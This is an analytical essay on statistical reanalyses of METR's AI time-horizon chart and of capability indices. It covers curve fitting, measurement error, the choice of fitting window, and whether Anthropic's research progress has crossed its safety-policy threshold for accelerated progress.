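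The more general argument holds up better. If progress comes from a series of technologies that each level off, it can look exponential for as long as new ones keep arriving, and no curve fitted to past data can show whether the next one will. Ge and colleagues prove a version of this for a product of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially at first, more slowly as each component levels off, and hardly at all after the last. In that version, doubling times can only get longer, which doesn't match the shorter doubling times since 2023. A technology that arrives late, as reasoning does in their fitted model, can speed up growth for a while. They present their curves as a plausible alternative to METR's, not as a rigorous forecast.

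### Four curves with the same past

In the same month, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) compared several curves on more equal terms. METR estimates each AI model's horizon first and then draws the trend line. Moss estimated everything together in a Bayesian model, which combines the data with assumptions made beforehand. This Bayesian model is in the same family as the Epoch Capabilities Index but uses individual tasks. Each task's difficulty depends on how long people take to complete it and on a random element, because two one-hour tasks may not be equally hard.

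Moss then let ability follow one of four curves over time: a straight line, which gives the horizon a constant doubling time; a quadratic, which speeds up; a power law, which can do either; and an S-curve with a ceiling. All four fitted about equally well, even when Moss scored them on results left out of the fit. Their average forecasts for when models will succeed half the time on very long tasks are far apart:

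| Curve | Tasks of one month | Tasks of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant doubling time | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never |

(The 125 years come from a forecasting group, AI Futures, which uses that horizon as a threshold for fully automated coding.)

An invented example shows how two curves can nearly match over the period with data and still diverge like this afterwards. Two horizons start at the same length. The first doubles three times a year throughout. The second starts at a rate of 2.5 doublings a year, and that rate rises steadily by 0.5 doublings a year each year. When the data end after two years, both have doubled six times. Halfway through, they differ by a quarter of a doubling, or 19%, which is much less than the uncertainty in any single model's horizon.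 Three years after the data end, the second horizon is more than 13 times as long as the first.

Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The estimated date stayed where the initial assumptions had put it, so the data contained almost no information about it. But when the power law could bend either way, it bent upwards, and Moss found no support for growth slower than exponential. This counts against the slowdown in Ge and colleagues' curves, although the version with a ceiling also fitted well.

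Assuming a constant doubling time, Moss estimated it at 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), matching METR's 131 days for models since 2023. Moss points out that the interval is too narrow because the model treats human task times as exact.

Developments since then haven't settled which curve is right. Doubling Opus 4.5's 320 minutes on the January suite every 4.3 months gives about 25 hours in September 2026. A 40-hour working week is 0.7 doublings longer, as an accelerating curve would predict. But January's change of suite shifted GPT-5's time horizon by 0.6 doublings, and another change that large could explain nearly all of the difference.

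### The 80% horizon

Moss's other main claim was that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The argument depends on two meanings of "80% success". A typical horizon is the task length at which a model solves a task of average difficulty 80% of the time. A marginal horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in 80% of all attempts across easy and hard tasks.

The typical and marginal horizons can differ greatly. Suppose that at some task length a model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty, 98% on the easiest third and 20% on the hardest third. Its overall success rate is 66%, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. The overall rate reaches 80% only on shorter tasks, so the marginal horizon is shorter than the typical one. At 80% success, Moss put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical horizon at 21 minutes and its marginal horizon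 at 0.8 minutes, while METR's figure was about 15 minutes. At 50% success, the two definitions agree.

Moss had assumed that METR computes something close to the typical horizon. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that its result is closer to the marginal horizon, because the method fits each curve to every attempt at every task, including tasks that are hard or easy for their length. These differences in difficulty flatten the curve, which shortens the 80% horizon without any separate adjustment. Moss accepted that the original description was wrong but doubted that METR's figure matches either definition.

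A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model that also used the marginal definition. It gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading AI models. For the newest AI model in Moss's data, probably Opus 4.5, METR's estimate was 42 minutes and Moss's marginal estimate was 5 minutes. Since the statistician's horizons were about twice METR's, they were about 16 times Moss's for this model, even though both used the same definition.

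The statistician thought the treatment of guessed task lengths was the likely cause. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had to rely on an expert's estimate of the length for 29% of its tasks. Moss's model counts errors in these estimates as real differences in difficulty, which makes the tasks look more varied and the marginal horizon shorter. The statistician calculated the horizons using only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. So neither Moss's claim of a tenfold overstatement nor the 80% horizon itself is established.

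The dispute matters less for the forecast dates. Switching from the typical to the marginal definition delays Moss's forecast for month-long tasks at 80% success by 11 months with the quadratic curve and by 20 months with a constant doubling time. The 20-month delay exceeds the maximum of roughly one year that Moss gives in the summary.

### Fourteen tasks between one hour and four

*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025), published before either of these reanalyses, looked at which tasks determined the newest horizons. During 2025, the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to more than four. METR's first suite had only 14 tasks in that range, and the descriptions of many tasks were public. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, two areas in which companies were already training their models. A company could raise its measured horizon, even unintentionally,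 by training on similar tasks.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's measured time horizon. The model succeeded in about 60% of attempts at one- to two-hour tasks, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it failed all six two- to four-hour tasks. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests. shash42 suspected that Anthropic had deliberately avoided training the model in hacking, which would make the low horizon partly a result of safety policy.

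shash42 doesn't accuse any company of aiming at METR's chart. As the previous section described, METR found that excluding its public tasks barely changed most models' 50% horizons, which is evidence against direct memorisation. It doesn't rule out an advantage from practice on similar private tasks. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026), METR acknowledges that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two.

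shash42 also suspected that the exponential trend came almost automatically from METR's method. Using only each model's overall accuracy and one fixed slope, without looking at which tasks it had solved, shash42 reproduced the trend in the horizons.

If task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 16 hours, they span about 16 doublings, so each extra doubling of the horizon takes about 6 percentage points of accuracy. A commenter noted that Opus 4.5 solved about 75% of METR's suite, GPT-5 about 70% and o3 about 66%. The corresponding horizons on the first suite were 289, 138 and 94 minutes. A chart of the raw scores would have shown a gain of 9 points over most of a year, which sceptics could easily have presented as stagnation.

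Megan Kinniment, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, replied that the type of curve doesn't produce the trend. She replaced the S-shaped success curve with a crude straight line and still got exponential growth. She attributed this growth to the roughly logarithmic spread of METR's task lengths and the roughly steady rise in models' scores on them. METR chose the spread of task lengths, but the steady rise comes from the models, since nothing in the method forces it. If models had stopped improving for several months, the horizons would have stopped growing too.

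Two other checks support her. A commenter estimated each model's success rate at every length using only tasks of similar length, without assuming an overall curve shape. The uncertainty grew but the trend stayed much the same, and shash42 wrote that this had made the choice of curve seem less important. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) used curves that can take any shape as long as success never rises with task length. Their mean squared error on left-out results was about 8% lower than that of METR's curves. For 18 models from March 2023 to December 2025, the 50% and 80% horizons both doubled every 121 days with METR's curves, compared with every 130 and 111 days, respectively, with Gulyas's.

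The reanalyses changed individual models' time horizons much more than the overall trend. Gulyas puts GPT-5's horizon at 1.8 hours, about half of METR's estimate of 214 minutes on the January suite. Errors of this size have little effect on the trend line because the series covers so many doublings. The small number of tasks remains a serious problem for estimating the latest model's horizon or ranking it against a rival, as shash42 argued, but it matters much less for estimating the slope over several years.

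### Uncertain human times

The chart also depends on human completion times, which METR treats as exact. In the November 2026 check mentioned at the start, ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in these times when estimating the horizons and the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

The horizons were less stable. Their confidence intervals widened by 14% when ErnestScribbler allowed for random errors in the human times. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, every horizon would shift by a factor of up to 2.3.

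Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 3 hours, and a third gives up after 6. METR's geometric mean of the successful times is about 2.4 hours. If the third person would have needed at least 6 hours, the mean for all three is at least 3.3 hours, or 35% more. Using only successful times therefore understates the task's difficulty and the horizon of a model that solves it. METR's other self-checks mostly pointed towards shorter 50% horizons for the newest models, so this correction partly offsets them.

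The doubling time hardly changes, because a 2.3-fold error on every task raises every point on the chart by the same 1.2 doublings. With a doubling time of 131 days, predictions from the chart of when models will reach a given horizon would be off by about five months.

ErnestScribbler identified one possible error that wouldn't cancel out, but lacked the data to test for it and has asked METR to provide them. METR may have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks. The listed times of long tasks would then be too short relative to those of short ones, and the chart would understate the growth rate. If the times are right for one-minute tasks, but a task listed at 16 hours would take people as skilled as those who did the one-minute tasks 32 hours, there are 10.9 doublings between the two instead of 9.9, which shortens the average doubling time by 9%. If the whole error arose between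 one hour and 16, that range would contain 5 doublings instead of 4, and recent progress would be 25% faster than METR's figures imply.

### When equal ratios are not equal gains

On METR's logarithmic chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested in October 2026 whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. They used 228 tasks and 26 models and changed METR's equation to

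log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, α is the model's ability, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as difficulty rises. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. METR's method assumes f is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces joined smoothly, and required only that difficulty never falls as tasks get longer. They used the same spline for all the models.

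The result was close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. Tasks that took people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took them 2 minutes. Suppose that each doubling of length adds 1 unit of difficulty elsewhere but only 0.1 units in this range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 then requires a gain in ability of 0.33 units, and going from 30 minutes to 5 hours one of 3.3, although both multiply the horizon by ten. (The 0.1 is invented, but the contrast is the one they found.)

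To test whether the extra flexibility improved predictions, they repeatedly fitted the curves to four-fifths of the task families and predicted results on the rest. On all 12 measures they tried, their two versions did better than a METR-style curve with one slope for all models. Much of the gain came from six models, mostly from the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Several of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves were nearly the same, so the correction has little effect on the newest points.

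The more complex of the two versions also accounts for a model's repeated attempts at the same task tending to have the same outcome. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks, and running a model more often can't make up for a small task suite.

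Nguyen and Fithian say they do not challenge the exponential growth, and one of their results gives METR's chart some support. When they converted their ability scores (α) to METR's scale, the scores matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than their own corrected horizons did. A model's ability score depends on all its results, so one flat stretch hardly affects it. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of general ability on these tasks than of the length of task a model can do, even though its axis is in minutes.

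This criticism of the units is convincing, and it makes a rapid rise through the flat stretch, which the leading models crossed in 2023 and 2024, weak evidence of a large gain in ability. It also applies to longer tasks, because METR's January suite ended at 30 hours and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line beyond that. If tasks of one to four weeks were nearly equally hard for AI, horizons could jump from one week to four without much progress, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect this.

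Lewis's objection that no scale for AI capability has equal units goes further. Kwa gave a reason to think that a logarithmic scale is at least natural for work. A complicated task often consists of several simpler ones. Buying groceries, for example, consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving back. If each step up in complexity combines several tasks from the level below, the time required grows exponentially with complexity.

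### Measuring models against human reliability

A horizon at 50% success doesn't show how a model compares with people, because people fail too. By METR's method, its contractors had a 50% horizon of 98 minutes, compared with 137 for GPT-5. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026) proposes a human-relative horizon instead, defined as the longest task length at which a model is at least as reliable as METR's contractors. GPT-5 succeeds more often than the contractors on short tasks, but its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer, and the two rates are equal at about 4.5 hours.

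Measured this way, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. These rates correspond to about 80-fold and 3.4-fold growth per year. A hyperbola fitted the data better than an exponential and implied that models would match the contractors on tasks of every length by September 2026. The fit left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and according to the essay, the hyperbola's better fit depends heavily on such exclusions.

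The formula explains the speed. If m stands for the model, H for humans, h for a 50% horizon and β for how much the logit of success falls with each doubling of task length, the curves cross at length t, where

log₂ t = (β_m × log₂ h_m − β_H × log₂ h_H) / (β_m − β_H)

As the model's slope approaches the human slope, the denominator approaches zero and the crossing point approaches infinity. Opus 4.5 had a slope of 0.40, close to the contractors' 0.38, and an addendum gives the model's human-relative horizon as 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years.

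The author warns against taking this figure literally. The formula is very sensitive to the two slopes, which are rounded to two decimal places. Within that rounding, the crossing point could be anywhere from about 400 years to far longer than the age of the universe. If the slope for Opus 4.5 were 0.45 and everything else stayed the same, it would be about 70 days. The mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 shows that small errors in slope are a practical concern.

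The human curve is just as unreliable. It puts the contractors' success rate on 16-hour tasks at only 22%, and METR has cautioned that they had too little incentive to finish long tasks. If better-motivated people would succeed on 50%, Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon drops from 840,000 years to 36 minutes, slightly below the 39 minutes of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The projected date for matching people at every task length moves by only four months, to the end of 2026, but that date means little when the measure behind it can change this much.

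A commenter also suggested that Opus 4.5's curve may be flat because the model did surprisingly poorly on tasks well below its horizon. The author agreed that the model was somewhat less reliable on short tasks than the GPT-5 models. The human-relative horizon has a serious defect as a measure, because a model can lengthen it by failing more of the easy tasks, if that brings the model's slope closer to the human one.

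The essay is right that people don't achieve 50% success on tasks of every length, and that comparing models with people requires measuring both. Its 1.9-month doubling time describes a different quantity from METR's figure, so the two don't contradict each other. To measure that quantity reliably, METR would need to pay people well to attempt long tasks and to record their failures carefully.

### Four kinds of disagreement

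The reanalyses disagree with METR about four different things, and evidence on one often has little bearing on the others:

| Dispute | What the reanalyses found | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Level: how long are the horizons? | ErnestScribbler: up to 2.3 times longer or shorter. Moss: an 80% horizon of 5 minutes where METR has 42. | Open, especially for the newest models and for 80% success |
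| Rate: how fast do they double? | Moss: 4.3 months. Gulyas: 130 days instead of 121. ErnestScribbler: changes of less than 10%. | Close agreement for models since 2023 on METR's tasks |
| Curve shape: will the rate last? | Ge and colleagues: a slowdown in 2025 or 2026. Moss: four curves fit about equally well. | No slowdown so far; the data can't yet separate steady from accelerating growth |
| Meaning: what is a doubling worth? | Nguyen and Fithian: little between 2 and 30 minutes. shash42: a few points of accuracy. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*: 1.9-month doubling relative to people. | Unequal gains well supported up to 30 hours; comparison with people needs better human data |

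## How do start and end points decide whether progress is accelerating?

Anyone who says progress has sped up is comparing two slopes, one before some date and one after it. Each slope is fitted to only part of the record, so it is less certain than a slope fitted to the whole. The analyst must also choose where the earlier period starts, where the two periods meet and where the later one ends. These choices can matter more than the method of analysis. Most reanalyses of METR's data changed the doubling time since 2023 by about 10% or less. Moving the start of METR's trend line from 2019 to 2024 shortens the doubling time by 44% on its first task suite and by 55% on the next.

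### Few points and short windows

Suppose that a capability index rises by exactly 14 points a year, that a new frontier model comes out every two months, and that each model's measured score is typically 1.5 points too high or too low. Epoch AI's intervals for recent models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) imply errors of about that size. A least-squares line through the scores then gives these slopes:

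| Fitting window | Models | 95% range of the measured slope |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 4 | 6 to 22 points a year |
| One year | 7 | 11 to 17 |
| Two years | 13 | 12.7 to 15.3 |
| Four years | 25 | 13.5 to 14.5 |

Halving the window leaves about half as many models and half the time between the first and the last, which makes the estimated slope roughly two and a half times as uncertain. If an analyst compares the slope for the latest six months with the slope for the two years before, the ratio can fall anywhere from 0.4 to 1.6 even when progress is steady.

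Searching for the best break date makes this worse. Take eight models released half a year apart, whose true scores rise by 6 points each time, from 0 to 42. With small measurement errors, they score 0, 7, 12, 19, 24, 28, 36 and 44. An analyst who fits one line to the earlier models and another to the later ones can divide them in several places:

| Last model before the break | Points per half-year before | Points per half-year after | Ratio |
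|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 6.0 | 6.2 | 1.03 |
| Fourth | 6.2 | 6.8 | 1.10 |
| Fifth | 6.0 | 8.0 | 1.33 |

Dividing after the fifth model fits the scores best by a wide margin, so an analyst who used a program to minimize the error would divide there and report a 33% speed-up that never happened. With different errors in the scores, the program might have found a slowdown. This kind of search exaggerates whatever change it finds, and the usual margins of error for a slope are calculated as if the analyst had chosen the date beforehand.

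People can also move the date to suit an explanation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* argues that the break in METR's time horizons could safely be placed as late as mid-2024 if that fitted better with what people know about AI training. The commenter's preferred explanation was a reinforcement-learning method published that year. That explanation may be right, but if the date was chosen partly to fit it, the match between them is weak evidence for it.

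The last model on a chart has a particularly strong influence, and people tend to redraw charts when a striking model comes out. In the example with a new model every two months, a final score that is 3 points too high raises the one-year slope from 14 to 15.9 points a year, but the two-year slope only to 14.6. A chart of record scores can't correct such an error quickly, because a weaker successor sets no record. By Anthropic's calculation, Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, and Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly afterwards, only about 1 point above it. Opus 4.7 did not enter the calculation of the new slope, because Mythos Preview already held the record. (The two belong to different model families, so this doesn't show that the higher score was luck.)

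### Forecasts as a test of the window

A forecast gives a fairer test, because the forecaster can't choose the window to suit results that don't exist yet. On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had one of about five hours. Extending its 289 minutes on METR's first task suite to 31 December gives very different answers for different windows:

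| Fitting window | Doubling time | Projected horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours |

Cotra started from the rate for 2019 to 2025, which she estimated implied a little under 20 hours. Because progress may have been faster recently, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. The projection from the 2024 window is well outside that range.

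Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. The long-run rate predicted about 6 hours by then, and the rate since 2024 predicted a little under 8. The estimate was higher than any of the three windows implied, but its very wide confidence interval included all the predictions, and most of METR's later corrections put the horizon between 5 and 8 hours. This one result therefore could not show which window was right.

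The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would have been an even worse basis for a new trend. On METR's January suite, that step corresponds to the time horizon doubling every 62 days, and at that rate it would reach about 460 hours by the end of the year.

Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally either. In March she wrote that her forecast already looked much too conservative, partly because AI agents had completed some very precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take people weeks or months. Her new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

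By the autumn, the best models could finish tasks about a working week (40 hours) long. Extending the trend from Opus 4.5 to September gives 13 hours at the 2019–2025 rate and 30 hours at the rate since 2024. METR's change of task suite may account for some of the difference, but 40 hours is about three times the slower projection, which is good evidence that the 2019–2025 rate was too slow for 2026.

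Forecasts from short windows have also been badly wrong. Extending OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time for training compute from GPT-3 overestimated GPT-4's compute by a factor of about 15. A recent growth rate is a good forecast only while its cause lasts. *METR Time Horizons*, the essay that estimated recent growth at about ten times a year, up from about three times before 2024, predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been expanding reinforcement learning quickly from a small base, and could not keep doing so once it took up a sizable share of their computing budgets.

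### The break in 2024

Epoch AI searched for the date that best fit a change in the ECI's growth rate and found that the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. It started with 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a record on release. For each of 5,000 possible dates, it fitted a line whose slope could change on that date. The line with the smallest error changed slope on 8 April 2024, from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, a ratio of 1.85.

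To estimate the uncertainty, the analysts repeatedly resampled the models at random and searched again for the best break date. The middle 90% of results ran from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 for the break date. The bent line scored better than a straight one in 90% of the resamples on a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, and in about 80% on a stricter one. Both criteria count the break date as one ordinary parameter, which understates how much searching 5,000 dates helps the bent line fit noise. The evidence for some acceleration is fairly strong, but its size and date are uncertain.

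Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, about three weeks after the end of the range for the break date. The way the line was fitted may explain the mismatch. On Epoch AI's later scores, the record jumped from 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June to 136.6 for o1-mini in September. The two halves of the fitted line had to meet, so the line had to start rising faster before the jump to reach the higher scores.

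Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for such a jump and used a more demanding test. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a cutoff date, checked the curves' predictions against later models, then repeated this with later cutoff dates. They had decided beforehand to focus on predictions six months ahead. They also tried filling in the scores between releases, since a developer that releases models more often can appear to be progressing faster.

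They found acceleration in the ECI, in METR's time horizons and in an index of mathematics tests. On these measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curve shapes predicted nearly as well, so the analysis doesn't establish a precise rate.

An index based on WeirdML's machine-learning tasks showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on those conditions. The index also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The measures that did accelerate mainly cover mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

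Comparing types of model instead of periods also changes the ratio, from 1.85 to 2.3 for much the same event. In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that the record had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

### Anthropic since October 2025

The main current dispute is about a later trend break at a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, followed eleven weeks of work with access to Anthropic's internal data. The baseline ran from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR used the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, and included both public and unreleased models. It found that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times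 as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, a wider range than the confidence interval. Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

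METR estimated that overall progress on well-specified tasks was about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) opened its report by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning a range.

METR based its judgement on more than the AECI, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Outsiders therefore can't check how much that evidence supports the estimate that progress had become twice as fast. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

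They can make a rough check with the public ECI. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Epoch AI's scores for Anthropic's models rose by 12.9 points a year. Measuring the later slope from Sonnet 4.5 gives the following, depending on the end date:

| End of the later window | Best Anthropic score | Points a year since Sonnet 4.5 | Ratio to the earlier slope |
|---|---|---|---|
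| 5 February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 155.0 | 22.8 | 1.8 |
| 16 April (Claude Opus 4.7) | 155.9 | 16.5 | 1.3 |
| 28 May (Claude Opus 4.8) | 157.7 | 16.4 | 1.3 |
| 9 June (Claude Fable 5) | 162.5 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
| 24 July (no new record) | 162.5 | 19.1 | 1.5 |

One release raised the apparent speed-up from 1.3 to 1.7 between 28 May and 9 June. These slopes use only the first and last scores, so they change more than the slope of a line fitted to every model would.

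In November, Epoch AI reported a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Adding this score to the table gives a rate of 24 points a year and a ratio of 1.9, the same as METR's figure. This estimate is more reliable than the others because the later window now covers more than a year, but it uses a newer fit of the index and again ends on a record. If three months passed without another record, the ratio would fall to about 1.5.

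### A jump or a steeper slope?

The same points could reflect a single large improvement with Mythos Preview, followed by progress at the old pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could support this reading, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI.) He also argues that adding recent models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

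Only models from the second half of the year after October 2025 can clearly separate a steeper trend from a single jump, and several of those models are unreleased. On METR's chart, the newer AECI trend rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15. If the trend steepened in October 2025, it would be 7 points above the old trend after six months and 14 points above it after a year. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was 5.8 points above a slightly different version of the old trend, so a steeper trend and a single jump would have looked almost the same at that point. After a full year, a single jump would still leave models about 6 points above the old trend.

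dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw METR's chart in several ways: without trend lines, with public models only, and with only the Opus family. dprkay agrees that METR's data contradict a jump alone, but found that a jump combined with a smaller change of slope fitted well. In that version, progress after Mythos was 1.63 times as fast as before. Starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from using it, raised the figure to 1.69.

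Leaving out all Mythos models gave a slope of 34.8 points a year, steeper than METR's. dprkay doubts this can last, because the line would soon cross the one for the stronger Mythos models. The Opus models may have been catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs. dprkay also noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. They may be versions of the same underlying models as the public ones, in which case they add less independent evidence than separate models would.

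dprkay's tentative conclusion is that Anthropic is now progressing at about twice its old pace, as METR estimates, but that for much of 2026 the factor was nearer 1.5. The same post allows that the whole pattern could be noise. METR's strongest public point against a jump caused by one unusually large training run is its finding on training compute. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI, while thinking that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

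### One company at a time

nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic's slope roughly doubled but disputes what this means for AI as a whole. When the ECI is split by company, the 2024 acceleration appears in OpenAI's models and not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's own acceleration came in late 2025. On this reading, each company sped up once, by a factor of about two, and the leading edge of the field has not sped up twice to reach four times its original pace.

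The public scores support the first half of this argument. Anthropic's best score rose by about 11 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and by about 13 points a year from then to Sonnet 4.5, far less than a doubling. The claim that OpenAI sped up only once is harder to confirm because the result depends on the dividing point. OpenAI's best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 16.5 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro, almost no change. Moving the dividing point by two months, from GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro, gives 12.8 points a year before it and 21.1 after, an apparent speed-up of 65%.

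Growth in a combined total can also accelerate when no single company's growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025, and an annualized 8 in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing steadily by a factor of 3 to 4 a year and Anthropic by a factor of 10. Growth in the total sped up because the faster-growing company became a larger part of it. A chart of record scores can also accelerate when a fast-improving company takes the lead.

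nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning produced both breaks and simply reached Anthropic later. In that case Anthropic's faster pace would say little about AI speeding up AI research, since coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's break. One difficulty is that Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The explanation therefore requires the company to have expanded the method substantially only later that year. METR's view that other factors were important in late 2025 leaves room for this, but its evidence that AI has since become the main cause is among the redacted material.

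In October 2026, according to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But at the end of November, its AI chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that using AI to help build its successors had been a major factor in the recent gains.

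A steady trend at Google DeepMind is compatible with a faster one at Anthropic, because the companies use different indices and may have adopted AI assistance at different speeds. But Google DeepMind's steady trend and METR's lower ratio for all developers are both evidence against treating Anthropic's slope as the pace of the whole field. Both companies had a recent model above the old trend. Google DeepMind explained its model as an exception with a known cause, whereas METR had several later models suggesting that Anthropic's trend had changed.

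### A threshold defined by a slope

These choices have practical consequences under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. By Cotra's summary, progress meets the threshold only if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that automating that research is the cause, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

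Anthropic said in its public risk report in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had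 already crossed it.

The measurements are too imprecise to settle a disagreement this small. With a newer slope of 29 points a year and an earlier one of 15.3, the ratio is 1.9 and the threshold is 30.6. If the earlier slope were 14.5, only 0.8 points lower, the ratio would be exactly 2. Under the assumptions of the first table in this section, a slope measured over 19 months is uncertain by about plus or minus 2 points a year, more than twice that difference. Anthropic's earlier trend of 13.6 points a year would give a ratio of 2.1, although it comes from a previous version of the index.

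The threshold also depends on where the baseline starts. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it falls almost entirely after Epoch AI's estimated break in the ECI. A baseline that reached back to 2022 would probably give a slower rate and a threshold that is easier to cross. The policy refers to the fastest earlier rate, which is a reason to leave those years out, but the threshold then depends on how long a rate must last to count as sustained. From o1-mini in September 2024 to o1 in December, the record ECI rose by 6 points, a pace of 23 points a year. Doubling that pace would put the threshold at 46 points a year.

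The ratio also affects what people infer about AI's contribution to research. Cotra reasons that if compute keeps growing at its old rate, doubling overall progress requires improvements in training methods to arrive about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. In a simple economic model where researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the labour has to speed up by the square of that. Applying the same reasoning to METR's range gives:

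| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up in training methods | Speed-up in researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 1.4 | 1.6 to 1.8 | 2.6 to 3.2 |
| 1.9 | 2.4 to 2.8 | 5.5 to 7.8 |
| 2.9 | 3.9 to 4.8 | 15 to 23 |

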